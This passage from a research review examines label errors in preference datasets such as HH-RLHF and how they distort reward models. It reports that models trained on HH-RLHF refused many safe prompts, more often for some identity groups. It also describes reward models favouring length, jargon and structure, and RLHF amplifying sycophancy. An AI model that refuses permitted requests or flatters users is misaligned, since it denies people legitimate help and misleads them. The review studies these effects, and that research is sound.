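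Some preferences may also deserve less weight. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback, since people can want things that harm them or others. A reward model personalised to someone who labels carelessly would reproduce the carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising anything.

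The causes of disagreement suggest different ways of handling it. Length, format and level of detail account for much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and a chatbot can usually adapt to a user on these points without affecting anyone else. Refusals often affect third parties, so they need a rule that someone has chosen openly. The case for preserving disagreement is weakest for false statements, because an annotator who misses a mistake hasn't expressed a value.

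### Telling perspective from error

Repeating items is still the simplest way to test whether disagreement is stable, because annotators with settled preferences should nearly always make the same choice again. Latent reliability models can't replace this test, because they score annotators with settled minority preferences as inaccurate.

A real perspective should also show up across different items. Someone who prefers brief answers to travel questions should tend to prefer them for recipes. A developer could train one model that is given the annotator's identity and another that isn't, then compare their predictions on new pairs. If the first model predicts better, part of the disagreement is stable. Community Alignment has enough data to try this, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator.

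Annotators' explanations can help distinguish mistakes from valid variation when their labels alone are ambiguous. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, and explain every label. The same annotators later judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense for its label. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), this second round came two months later, and annotators didn't know whose explanations they were judging. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects their own explanation, and probably valid variation if other annotators also find the label reasonable.

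The method would have to be applied carefully to preferences, since some of Wu's participants justified responses they had rejected. An experiment that changes what annotators know would be more informative. If annotators preferred a response containing a false claim, the developer could point out the mistake and ask them to choose again. Those who switch probably missed the mistake the first time, and those who don't may care more about something else in the response.

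These tests can show that a preference is stable and informed, but the developer still has to decide whether the model should learn it.

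## What audits of public preference datasets found

People who use a public preference dataset usually can't ask the original annotators to choose again, so they have to check the labels against something else, such as their own reading, a model's scores or the other labels in the dataset. The share of labels they find suspect depends heavily on which check they use. For HH-RLHF, published figures range from 7% to 39%.

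Auditors have studied HH-RLHF the most, because it is public and widely used. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* counted more than 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it.

### What annotators preferred in the harmlessness half

For the harmlessness half, annotators first tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. They then marked the more harmful of two responses, and the dataset records the other as chosen. Annotators had no definition of harm to follow, so they interpreted it in very different ways. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* sorted the prompts into ten clusters, nine with recognisable themes such as theft, drugs, violence and racist language, and one it labelled "irrelevant". Some annotators asked about violent crimes, while others asked what you would write with alphabet soup or whether time only flows forward. The dataset doesn't record severity, so all these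 pairs count equally in training.

The researchers then read the chosen responses. They developed three categories from 400 conversations and applied them to a random sample of 4,200 conversations, a tenth of the harmlessness half of the dataset.

| Category | What the chosen response did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful | 11.8% |
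| Unhelpful | Failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answered the harmful request, or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups | 43.7% |

In the pairs behind the 43.7% figure, the alternative was worse, so the annotator may have correctly picked the milder of two harmful responses. The figure is therefore not a flip rate. The problem was the responses available to choose from, much as OpenAI's reward model went wrong because its data had too few examples of bad refusals. A reward model can learn from pairs of harmful responses which one is milder, but these pairs give it few examples of good refusals.

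Only one person read each conversation, so agreement on these categories could not be measured. The "acceptable" category also required the model to refuse or object, so an ordinary answer to the alphabet soup question fits none of the three categories well. But so few conversations were labeled acceptable that good refusals would still be in the minority even if a moderate number of conversations were misclassified.

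### What models trained on HH-RLHF did

The same researchers used DPO to train GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on the data, choosing these older models because none had gone through extensive safety training. They tested the models on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. After training on the helpfulness half alone, all three models refused almost nothing. After training on the full dataset, they refused many unsafe requests but also many safe ones.

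| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness half only | Unsafe prompts refused, full dataset | Safe prompts refused, full dataset | Safe prompts refused, identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

Some of the replies counted as refusals were expressions of confusion, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in replies stating that the model didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness half. We would expect this difference if nearly half of the winning "harmless" responses were failures to answer.

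The models also refused safe prompts about some groups more often than others. The researchers inserted 50 identity terms into prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". In the dataset, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness half, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness half.

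To test whether the data caused this, they removed every pair whose prompt contained one of the terms and retrained the models. Refusals of safe prompts then fell for almost all the terms, although Pythia's overall rate on XSTest rose slightly. The gap between groups could arise without prejudice in the labels. If annotators often mention a group while trying to provoke the model, a refusal or a confused reply will often win those comparisons, and a small model may learn to refuse whenever the group comes up. Today's models are far more capable, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

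### Two audits from 2024 that used reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different orders. For about 25% of these pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one, even though they had trained on the opposite label.

When a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, the average gap between the responses "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" was only 0.003. By contrast, a refusal to reveal a singer's home address scored 9.16 points higher than a reply that gave one.

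The researchers checked the method by having GPT-4 label the validation set, which they sorted by reward gap into groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the pairs with the most negative gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 95.6% of those with the largest positive gaps.

They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on either of the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths greatly improved them. This is good evidence that these labels contradict the rest of the dataset. Mistakes would produce this, but so would a minority of annotators with consistently different tastes. The method also can't detect a bias that most annotators share, because all ten models would learn it.

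In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) took eight high-scoring reward models from RewardBench, a public ranking, and counted how many agreed with each HH-RLHF label.

| Reward models that agreed with the label | Harmlessness half | Helpfulness half | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% | 18.7% |
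| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% | 37.1% |

In the first two rows, which make up 26% of the dataset, most of the reward models disagreed with the annotator. To find out why, Yeh and colleagues had three new annotators judge 40 pairs from each row and explain their choices. Unlike Anthropic's annotators, they could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

The researchers then looked for causes in three groups of pairs. In the first, the original label conflicted with the choice of most of the new annotators and all eight reward models. In the second, most of the new annotators called both responses bad. In the third, the new annotators disagreed with one another.

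| Source of unreliability | Label contradicted | Both bad | New annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criteria | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one pair whose label contradicted all eight reward models, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The annotator preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a large dog bed and toys. "Different criteria" covers cases where people prefer different approaches, such as a direct answer or a follow-up question. "Different thresholds" means that people noticed the same flaw but disagreed about how serious it was.

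Only clear mislabelling is plainly the annotator's mistake. Attentive people could disagree about the cases in the next three rows of the table, and in the last two rows neither response should have been preferred. The 26% is therefore better read as the share of labels worth rechecking than as an error rate.

### A 2026 audit of the HH-RLHF test set

Errors in a test set cause a different problem, because a model is marked wrong for preferring the better response. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors with a method based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that credits each member of a group with its average contribution across all possible subgroups. Calculating this exactly for a dataset would mean retraining a model on an enormous number of subsets, so they used an approximation that needs no training.

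They showed a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, a conversation with both responses and recorded the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. They then repeated the test with a similar pair and its label as an example, once for each of the 15 most similar pairs:

score = average over the 15 neighbours of [log P(label, given the neighbour) − log P(label)]

Next, they compared each pair's score with its neighbours' scores and flagged those that were much higher or lower. A very low score means similar cases favour the opposite choice. A very high score usually means the model initially gave the label a low probability and the examples raised it somewhat.

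The researchers flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs and showed each to Gemini 3.1 Pro, alongside the neighbour that contradicted it most. They asked whether either label was wrong, and Gemini confirmed 191 errors. In one, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving. The annotator preferred a response that suggests trying to drive first as a test over one that advises against driving if the user feels drunk and suggests a bus or an Uber.

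Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same comparisons. At least two of the three AI arbitrators confirmed 118 errors, but all three confirmed only 38. Each pair of arbitrators agreed on 60% to 68% of comparisons. Two arbitrators that each called the label wrong in 38% of comparisons, as Gemini did, would agree on 53% by chance. Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how readily each arbitrator called a label wrong.

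These counts are not estimates of the total number of errors, because the researchers selected pairs that looked suspicious. Their random control samples are more useful for estimating that total. Gemini marked the label wrong in 18.4% of random test pairs, compared with 31.5% of flagged ones. In the training set, it marked the label wrong in 14.9% of 1,490 random pairs and 32.4% of flagged ones. Flagging therefore helps to find errors, but most labels that Gemini would mark wrong are in unflagged pairs.

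Gemini's instructions also gave "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example guideline. Anthropic had asked its annotators about helpfulness and harmfulness separately, so some of the "errors" may be correct answers to the question the annotators were asked.

Song and colleagues also compared the test labels with the choices of three other models. These models disagreed with about 37% of all labels, but with 73% to 83% of the 191 labels that Gemini rejected and 87% to 95% of the 38 that all three arbitrators rejected. The researchers conclude that the benchmark penalises models for giving the preferred answer. However, the method flags labels partly because a language model assigns them a low probability. One of the three models, Qwen3.5-27B, already disagreed with 65% of the flagged labels before any arbitration. The researchers acknowledge that models and arbitrators may agree partly because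 they share assumptions.

### Noise estimates across datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range of figures. It estimates noise as the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident prediction. The paper gives little detail about the set-up.

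| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. The estimate for SHP is close to 50%, which is what coin-tossing would produce. But these figures can't be read as the share of preference pairs with flipped labels.

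HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so the researchers probably split each pair into two responses and labelled one good and the other bad. An earlier audit, *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), explicitly did this with the harmlessness half of the dataset. It points out that the split itself creates errors, because when both conversations in a pair are harmful, one is still labelled "harmless".

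They estimated that after the pairs were split, harmful and harmless conversations were about equally likely to carry the "harmless" label. A small language model trained on these labels predicted new labels correctly 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet models trained on whole pairs correctly predict about 70% of the choices in HH-RLHF's test set. The labels contain useful information about which of two responses is better, but almost none about whether a single response is good.

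The accuracy of those models is also evidence against a flip rate of 39%. If 39% of pair labels were random errors, even a perfect model would match only about 61% of new labels on average. A model that Yeh and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF matched 72%, so random errors can hardly exceed 28%. The total error rate could be higher only if some errors are systematic and the model learned to reproduce them.

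The low estimates, by contrast, can miss errors. HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF score each response, and Pan and colleagues used a cut-off to turn HelpSteer's helpfulness scores and PKU-SafeRLHF's severity levels into yes-or-no labels. If two responses fall on the same side, they get the same label, and an error in their ranking disappears. The reported prediction errors also imply that only about 10% of HelpSteer's responses fell on the smaller side. If the researchers gave Cleanlab the same labels, a classifier could look accurate by nearly always predicting the more common one, and Cleanlab would probably flag few labels.

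Zhu and colleagues reached quite different figures for the same sources: 4.5% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 15.1% for the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. They assumed that similar texts should have the same true label, and flagged a text's label when it differed from those of the texts most like it.

They also tested their method against human judgment, though on toxicity labels for online comments rather than on preference data. Human annotators rechecked 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 unflagged ones. They found label errors in 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the unflagged ones, so more than half of the flags were false alarms. The method had flagged only 4.8% of the dataset, but these results imply that people would dispute about 20% of its labels.

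### Preference optimisation datasets and the UltraFeedback bug

In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (November 2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues compared five open DPO datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They scored every response with one reward model, FsfairX, and checked whether the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. In the first four datasets, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. A second reward model gave broadly similar results. Agreement was higher for the code dataset, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot.

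In Djuhera and colleagues' audit, 20% to 30% of UltraFeedback's labels look wrong, whereas Pan and colleagues estimate 6.1%. Both teams used FsfairX, but Pan and colleagues used its internal representations of the text and trained their own small model to produce scores. Much of the gap probably exists because the teams asked different questions. Two nearly equal responses may both count as good, so their separate labels look fine, but a reward model still has to rank one above the other. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that many of the mismatches involve near-identical responses or arbitrary choices.

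UltraFeedback also had a much more serious fault, caused by a scoring bug. According to Wu, correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. People found the bug only months after the dataset's release, when they inspected the data manually.

UltraFeedback has responses from several models for each prompt, so a changed winner doesn't always reverse a preference pair. The old winner may still be better than the response it was paired with. Even so, the damage is comparable to what very careless annotators would cause. If half of all annotators clicked at random, about a quarter of the labels in a two-way comparison would be wrong. Gold questions and repeated items test the annotator, so they would not reveal such a bug if it were in the code that processes the answers.

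A fault like this can also affect audits of other datasets. Yeh and colleagues name UltraFeedback as typical training data for the kind of reward model they used to judge HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on the faulty version could wrongly flag good labels in another dataset.

### When disagreement with a model counts as an error

The estimates for HH-RLHF differ because the auditors used different standards and different units.

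| Audit | What it checked | Standard | Share of labels in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Pairs | All eight outside reward models disagree | 7.1% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Pairs | At least five of the eight disagree | 25.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairs | Ten reward models trained on the same data | About 25% |
| Song and colleagues | Random pairs | Gemini, with a contrasting pair | 14.9% (training), 18.4% (test) |
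| Zhu and colleagues | Single conversations, harmlessness half | Labels of similar conversations | 15.1% |
| Pan and colleagues | Probably single responses | Classifier predictions | 39.0% |

All these audits count a label as doubtful when a model, or a calculation based on a model's representation of the text, disagrees with it. But the model can also be wrong. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the model makes independent errors on a share m of the pairs, then

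disagreement = e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)

A model and a set of labels disagree on 25.5% of pairs if each is independently wrong on 15%, and on 25% if every label is correct and the model is wrong on 25%. Auditors who find about 25% disagreement therefore can't distinguish these cases unless they know how accurate the model is.

Shared errors bias the estimate in the other direction. If most annotators and the reward model overrate long responses, the audit will pass the biased labels and flag the careful ones. Cleaning the dataset based on these flags would strengthen the bias, and a test set cleaned the same way would make the result look like an improvement.

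Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and eight reward models trained on similar data may make the same ones. Agreement among all eight is still better evidence than one model's output, but it doesn't replace human review.

### Findings that don't depend on a model's verdict

Human judgements alone suggest that HH-RLHF has many unreliable labels. If both groups in each study were equally accurate and made independent errors, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators would imply an error rate of about 24.5%, and the 56.1% match in Wu's study would imply 32.5%. The second figure could be too high because Wu's participants may have been less careful than the original annotators. Both figures also count differences in taste as errors.

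The human check by Yeh and colleagues supports a lower figure for plain mistakes. People judged 40 pairs sampled from the group in which all eight reward models disagreed with the label. The published percentages are consistent with people contradicting 33 of those labels, 21 of which were clearly wrong. The group makes up 7.1% of the dataset, so clear mistakes within it would account for roughly 4% of all labels. The true share should be higher, because annotators will also have made clear mistakes on pairs where at least one reward model agreed with them.

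The finding that responses in the harmlessness half are poor also holds up, because two teams read the responses and reached it. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* classifies 88% of the chosen responses as harmful or unhelpful, and the new annotators recruited by Yeh and colleagues often answered "both are bad" for pairs from this half.

Song and colleagues also audited HelpSteer2 responses with the top helpfulness score of 4. They looked for responses that made the model worse at predicting similar top-rated ones, and paired them with similar responses that had scored 0 or 1. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a control group. In one pair, both responses answered a student's request for studies on road-reporting systems with sources that the researchers could not verify, but one annotator gave the first response a 4 and another gave the second a 1. Other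 top-rated responses contained wrong calendar dates or ignored formatting instructions. Anyone can check a citation or a date, so those findings hold even if Gemini is an unreliable judge of quality.

The evidence doesn't support ranking the datasets by noise. HelpSteer may well have more reliable labels than HH-RLHF, but their estimates (3.6% and 39%, respectively) don't show this, because they measure different things. None of these audits made a fair comparison, which would have the same people recheck random pairs from both datasets, with "both are bad" as an option.

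## How label errors distort the reward model

The audits put between 7% and 39% of HH-RLHF's labels in doubt, but the damage from errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. The reward model mostly learns a weaker version of people's preferences when errors fall on pairs at random, but it can learn the opposite preferences when the same number of errors all favour one kind of response.

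### Random flips shrink the reward gap

Suppose a share P of careful people prefer response A to response B, and each label then flips with probability e, whatever the responses contain. A recorded label favours A if the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or if the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. The observed share is therefore

observed preference for A = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e

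If the true probability P that one response is preferred over another is 0.9, and each label is flipped with probability 0.2, the expected share of labels favoring that response is 0.74. A Bradley–Terry model that fits this share exactly has a reward gap of 1.05 between the two responses instead of 2.20.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the order survives:

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½)

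If fewer than half the labels flip, the response that most people prefer still gets most of the labels. At a flip rate of 50% every pair looks like a tie, and above 50% the less popular response gets most of the labels.

Random flips shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, the observed preference can't exceed 80%, so the learned reward gap can't exceed 1.39.

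| True preference for A | True reward gap | Observed preference | Observed reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Suppose annotators compare a good answer with a clumsy one, which loses 90% of the time, and with a dangerous one, which loses 99% of the time. The dangerous answer's true score is 2.4 points below the clumsy one's. After the label flips, the gap estimated from these comparisons is only 0.3 points.

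Flips also make labels less informative, so a developer needs more labels to detect a slight preference with the same confidence. The number needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) derive the same factor for DPO and related methods, in which the policy itself serves as the reward model. They assume two groups of examples with opposite correct answers and measure how far apart the groups are in the model's internal representation. With enough data and compact, well-separated groups, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate approaches 50%. If the groups overlap, the model needs far more data to tolerate the same flip rate.

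They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on two Anthropic datasets about behaviours a model might show. The examples about "willingness to make acausal trades" were more than three times as far apart as those about "desire to remove safety precautions", and the model stayed accurate on them up to a higher flip rate. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated both datasets less well and was less robust to flips, so the flip rate a dataset can tolerate also depends on the model.

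### The same number of errors with a bias

Suppose people prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one 70% of the time. If 28% of labels flip at random, 58.8% of all labels still favour the short answer, but its reward advantage falls from 0.85 to 0.36.

Now suppose that hurried annotators sometimes pick the longer answer as a shortcut. This reverses 40% of the labels that would have favoured the short answer and none of the others. The overall flip rate is again 28% (40% of 70%), but the short answer now wins only 42% of the labels, and the long, wrong answer gets a reward 0.32 higher.

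More data would make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. With 10,000 labels, the estimate of 42% has a margin of error of about one point, so the model would almost certainly get the order wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect reward models to learn errors like this, because standard training does not remove those that consistently point one way.

This bias reverses only some pairs. When it flips 40% of the labels that favor the short answer, the short answer still gets most of the labels if more than 83% of people prefer it. A developer who spot-checks obvious cases could therefore find nothing wrong, even though the model has reversed every closer case in which most people prefer the short answer.

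The flip rate alone can't distinguish these two datasets. An audit would also have to record which response each error favoured and check whether those responses had something in common.

### Experiments with random flips

Researchers can measure the effect of random errors by flipping labels on purpose. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this with HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of votes from the comparison site now called Arena, training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. The researchers concluded that performance is largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong.

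These percentages make the models look better than they are, because a model that only guessed would also keep much of its accuracy. Reward models usually match about 70% of HH-RLHF's test labels, and guessing would match 50%, which is 71% as many. Llama2-7B kept 78.9% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF, which would leave it at only about 55% if it started at 70%. The other three models kept around 90%, which would leave them at roughly 63%.

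Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested a newer 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2's graded preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when they replaced a quarter of the grades with random ones, to 75.7% at half and to 72.2% at three-quarters. The scale has seven points with a tie in the middle, so a random grade reverses the winner only three times in seven, and replacing three-quarters of the grades reverses about 32% of preferences.

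The same study also tested "systematic shift" noise, which barely affected accuracy even when it changed every label. The shift moved each grade one step up or down at random, so it favoured no feature of the responses and did not test systematic bias as defined here. It also never reversed a winner, since "slightly better" could become only "better" or a tie.

Wu measured the size of the reward gap as well as accuracy. He trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. He repeated each run with several random seeds and left the test labels unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It fell to chance level only at 50%, a drop of 17.4 points.

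The average reward gap shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved at a flip rate of 16.3% in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one.

Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but the evidence for this is weak. If a model fitted the labels exactly, its average gap would halve at a flip rate of 25% or less. The smaller model's result fits this limit, but the larger one's does not. Both estimates come from a curve through only five flip rates, none between 30% and 50%. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B was the least robust model on HH-RLHF, even though it was many times larger than some of the others.

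HH-RLHF also contained errors before Wu added any. He estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were wrong, but the agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and annotators suggests about 24.5%. If the higher estimate is right, the gap halved at a total error rate of about 33% for the smaller model and 41% for the larger one.

### How accuracy can hold while the gap halves

The two studies seem to disagree about how robust reward models are because they measured different things. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. If 90% of people prefer response A to response B, a reward model that scores A higher matches 90% of clean labels whether the gap between the scores is 2.20 or 1.05.

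Shen and colleagues saw the same shrinkage. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, which they describe as growing uncertainty rather than reversed preferences. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels even improved calibration. The average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the original models were overconfident.

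If every reward gap halved, a developer could restore the policy's behaviour by halving β, the strength of the penalty on moving away from the starting model. Random label flips do more harm because they shrink large gaps most, and they also change how real models, trained on limited data, rank some pairs.

Many of these changes don't show up in accuracy. At a flip rate of 10%, Wu's model chose differently from the clean model on 11.3% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. About 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to chance in training, since retraining on the same clean labels would also change the model's choice on a few pairs where the two responses score almost equally.

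### Random errors that come out as a preference for length

Even Wu's clean model tended to score longer responses higher, with a correlation of 0.16 between length and score. The correlation rose to 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels flipped and to 0.29 with 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but by then all the scores were close to zero, and a different measure that uses only the order of the scores reached 0.39. Wu compares this 0.39 with the clean model's 0.16, which exaggerates the increase because the two measures are not comparable.

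The result at 50% is still surprising because, with half the labels flipped at random, they no longer favour longer or shorter responses and can't have taught the model to order responses by length. That tendency must come from the network or the training process. When labels carry little information about quality, such tendencies may account for more of the score.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that any systematic bias in a learned reward is a "statistical footprint" of the feedback. This claim holds under the paper's assumptions of unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any pattern. But Wu's experiment suggests that a real reward model can also acquire a bias that its labels don't contain, so random errors may be more harmful than the formula implies.

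### When hard pairs attract more errors

Annotators rarely make mistakes at the same rate on every pair of responses. They err more often when the two responses are close in quality, or long and technical. Researchers call such errors instance-dependent noise, because the chance of a wrong label depends on the pair.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that annotators are right more often when the true scores are further apart. In one version of their model,

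P(annotator picks the better response) = σ(c × true reward gap)

where c is the annotator's skill. At c = 0 the annotator guesses, and as c grows the annotator approaches perfection. If the scores of responses to a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an annotator with a skill of 1 picks the better response 67.5% of the time. Doubling the skill raises this to 77.8%, and so does doubling the spread of the scores. A project can therefore get many wrong labels from competent annotators if it keeps showing them similar responses.

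This pattern of error is the easiest for a Bradley–Terry model to handle. Because the formula has the same form as the model's own, the fitted gap is c times the true gap. Halving an annotator's skill halves every fitted gap, large or small.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a broad class of errors that depend on how close the choice is preserves the order of the underlying probabilities. But errors that depend on something else, such as length, can still distort the scores, even if annotators are right more than half the time on every pair. Suppose 90% of careful people would prefer the better response in each pair, and annotators mislabel 5% of short pairs and 40% of long ones. The reward gap is then 1.82 for short pairs but only 0.32 for long ones. The reward model ranks both kinds correctly but rewards the policy much less for improving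 its long answers.

The order reverses wherever annotators are wrong more often than right. Pan and colleagues show why by splitting the expected training loss for an item into two terms, one pulling the model towards the true label and the other towards wrong labels, each weighted by how often those labels occur. Once the flip rate for a type of item passes 50%, a model that fits the labels learns the error.

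### Experiments with errors that follow a pattern

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested what happens when preference labels are flipped according to a rule. They used features that might make a pair hard to judge, such as response length, how poorly a language model predicts the text, and the gap between the two responses' scores. A simulated noise model turned these features into a flip probability, and the researchers flipped the label of every pair whose probability was above a cut-off. They trained Pythia-1B with ordinary DPO and tested it on clean labels from UltraFeedback and HH Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses are unusually easy to tell apart.

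A model that learned both the true preferences and the flipping rule perfectly would get every unflipped type of pair right and every flipped type wrong. The second column gives the resulting accuracy.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy if the model learned the rule perfectly | HH Golden | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 98.9% | 68.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 93.5% | 61.8% |
| 20% | 80% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
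| 30% | 70% | 73.3% | 55.4% |
| 40% | 60% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

The results for HH Golden are within four points of the second column throughout, which suggests that the model learned the errors almost as well as the preferences. With random flips at the same rates and enough data, accuracy on such an easy dataset should have stayed close to 99%. If developers knew the flip rate for each pair, they could correct the loss for it. Xu and colleagues try to do this by estimating the rate during training.

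Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps in one condition and the 30% with the largest gaps in another. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while flipping the clear ones left it largely intact. The smaller model's rankings differed from those of the model trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs after the close pairs were flipped, 23% after the clear pairs were flipped, and 20% after random flips at the same rate.

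Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. This is true of correctly labelled pairs, because the loss has a larger gradient when the predicted gap is small. But the gradient is largest when a clear pair has the wrong label, which should make those flips more damaging than flips on close pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore doesn't explain the result, and the experiment would be worth repeating on another dataset.

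Both experiments also corrupted labels more severely than ordinary annotation does, because they reversed every pair of a given type. An annotator who can't tell two responses apart will guess, and get about half of such pairs right. If annotators guessed on the closest 30% of pairs, 15% of all labels would be wrong, and the labels for those pairs would be uninformative rather than consistently backwards. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a milder simulation, in which labels are more likely to be flipped the closer the two responses are. Complete reversal is more realistic when annotators share a shortcut or misread an instruction in the same way.

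### Bias in real labels and real reward models

Human labels favour some features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that response length distorts people's preferences. In one case, controlling for length substantially changed the ranking of models based on crowdsourced votes.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels in the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets, with the reward models trained on it. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used list-style formatting, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

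The researchers then tested four reward models on pairs of responses designed to differ in one feature. For each of five features (length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness), they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 responses to exaggerate it, and three people judged each pair. The reward models scored the more structured response higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier one higher 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of all cases, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. They disagreed in only about 15% of cases for structure, because people mostly preferred the more structured response too.

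Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models magnify small imbalances in the training data. Part of this effect comes from counting which response scores higher and ignoring the margin. A 54.4% preference for jargon in the labels gives a reward gap of only 0.18, but if two responses differ in nothing else, the one with more jargon wins every time. A small tilt in the labels can become a nearly universal preference in the model's rankings, and a policy trained to maximize the score responds to those rankings.

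The study doesn't prove that the labels caused the models' preferences. Jargon may be more common in responses that are better for other reasons, in which case the annotators made no mistake and the reward model learned to reward the wrong feature. The underlying language models might also have favoured jargon before they were trained on any labels, as Wu's results for length suggest.

### Why held-out accuracy misses shared bias

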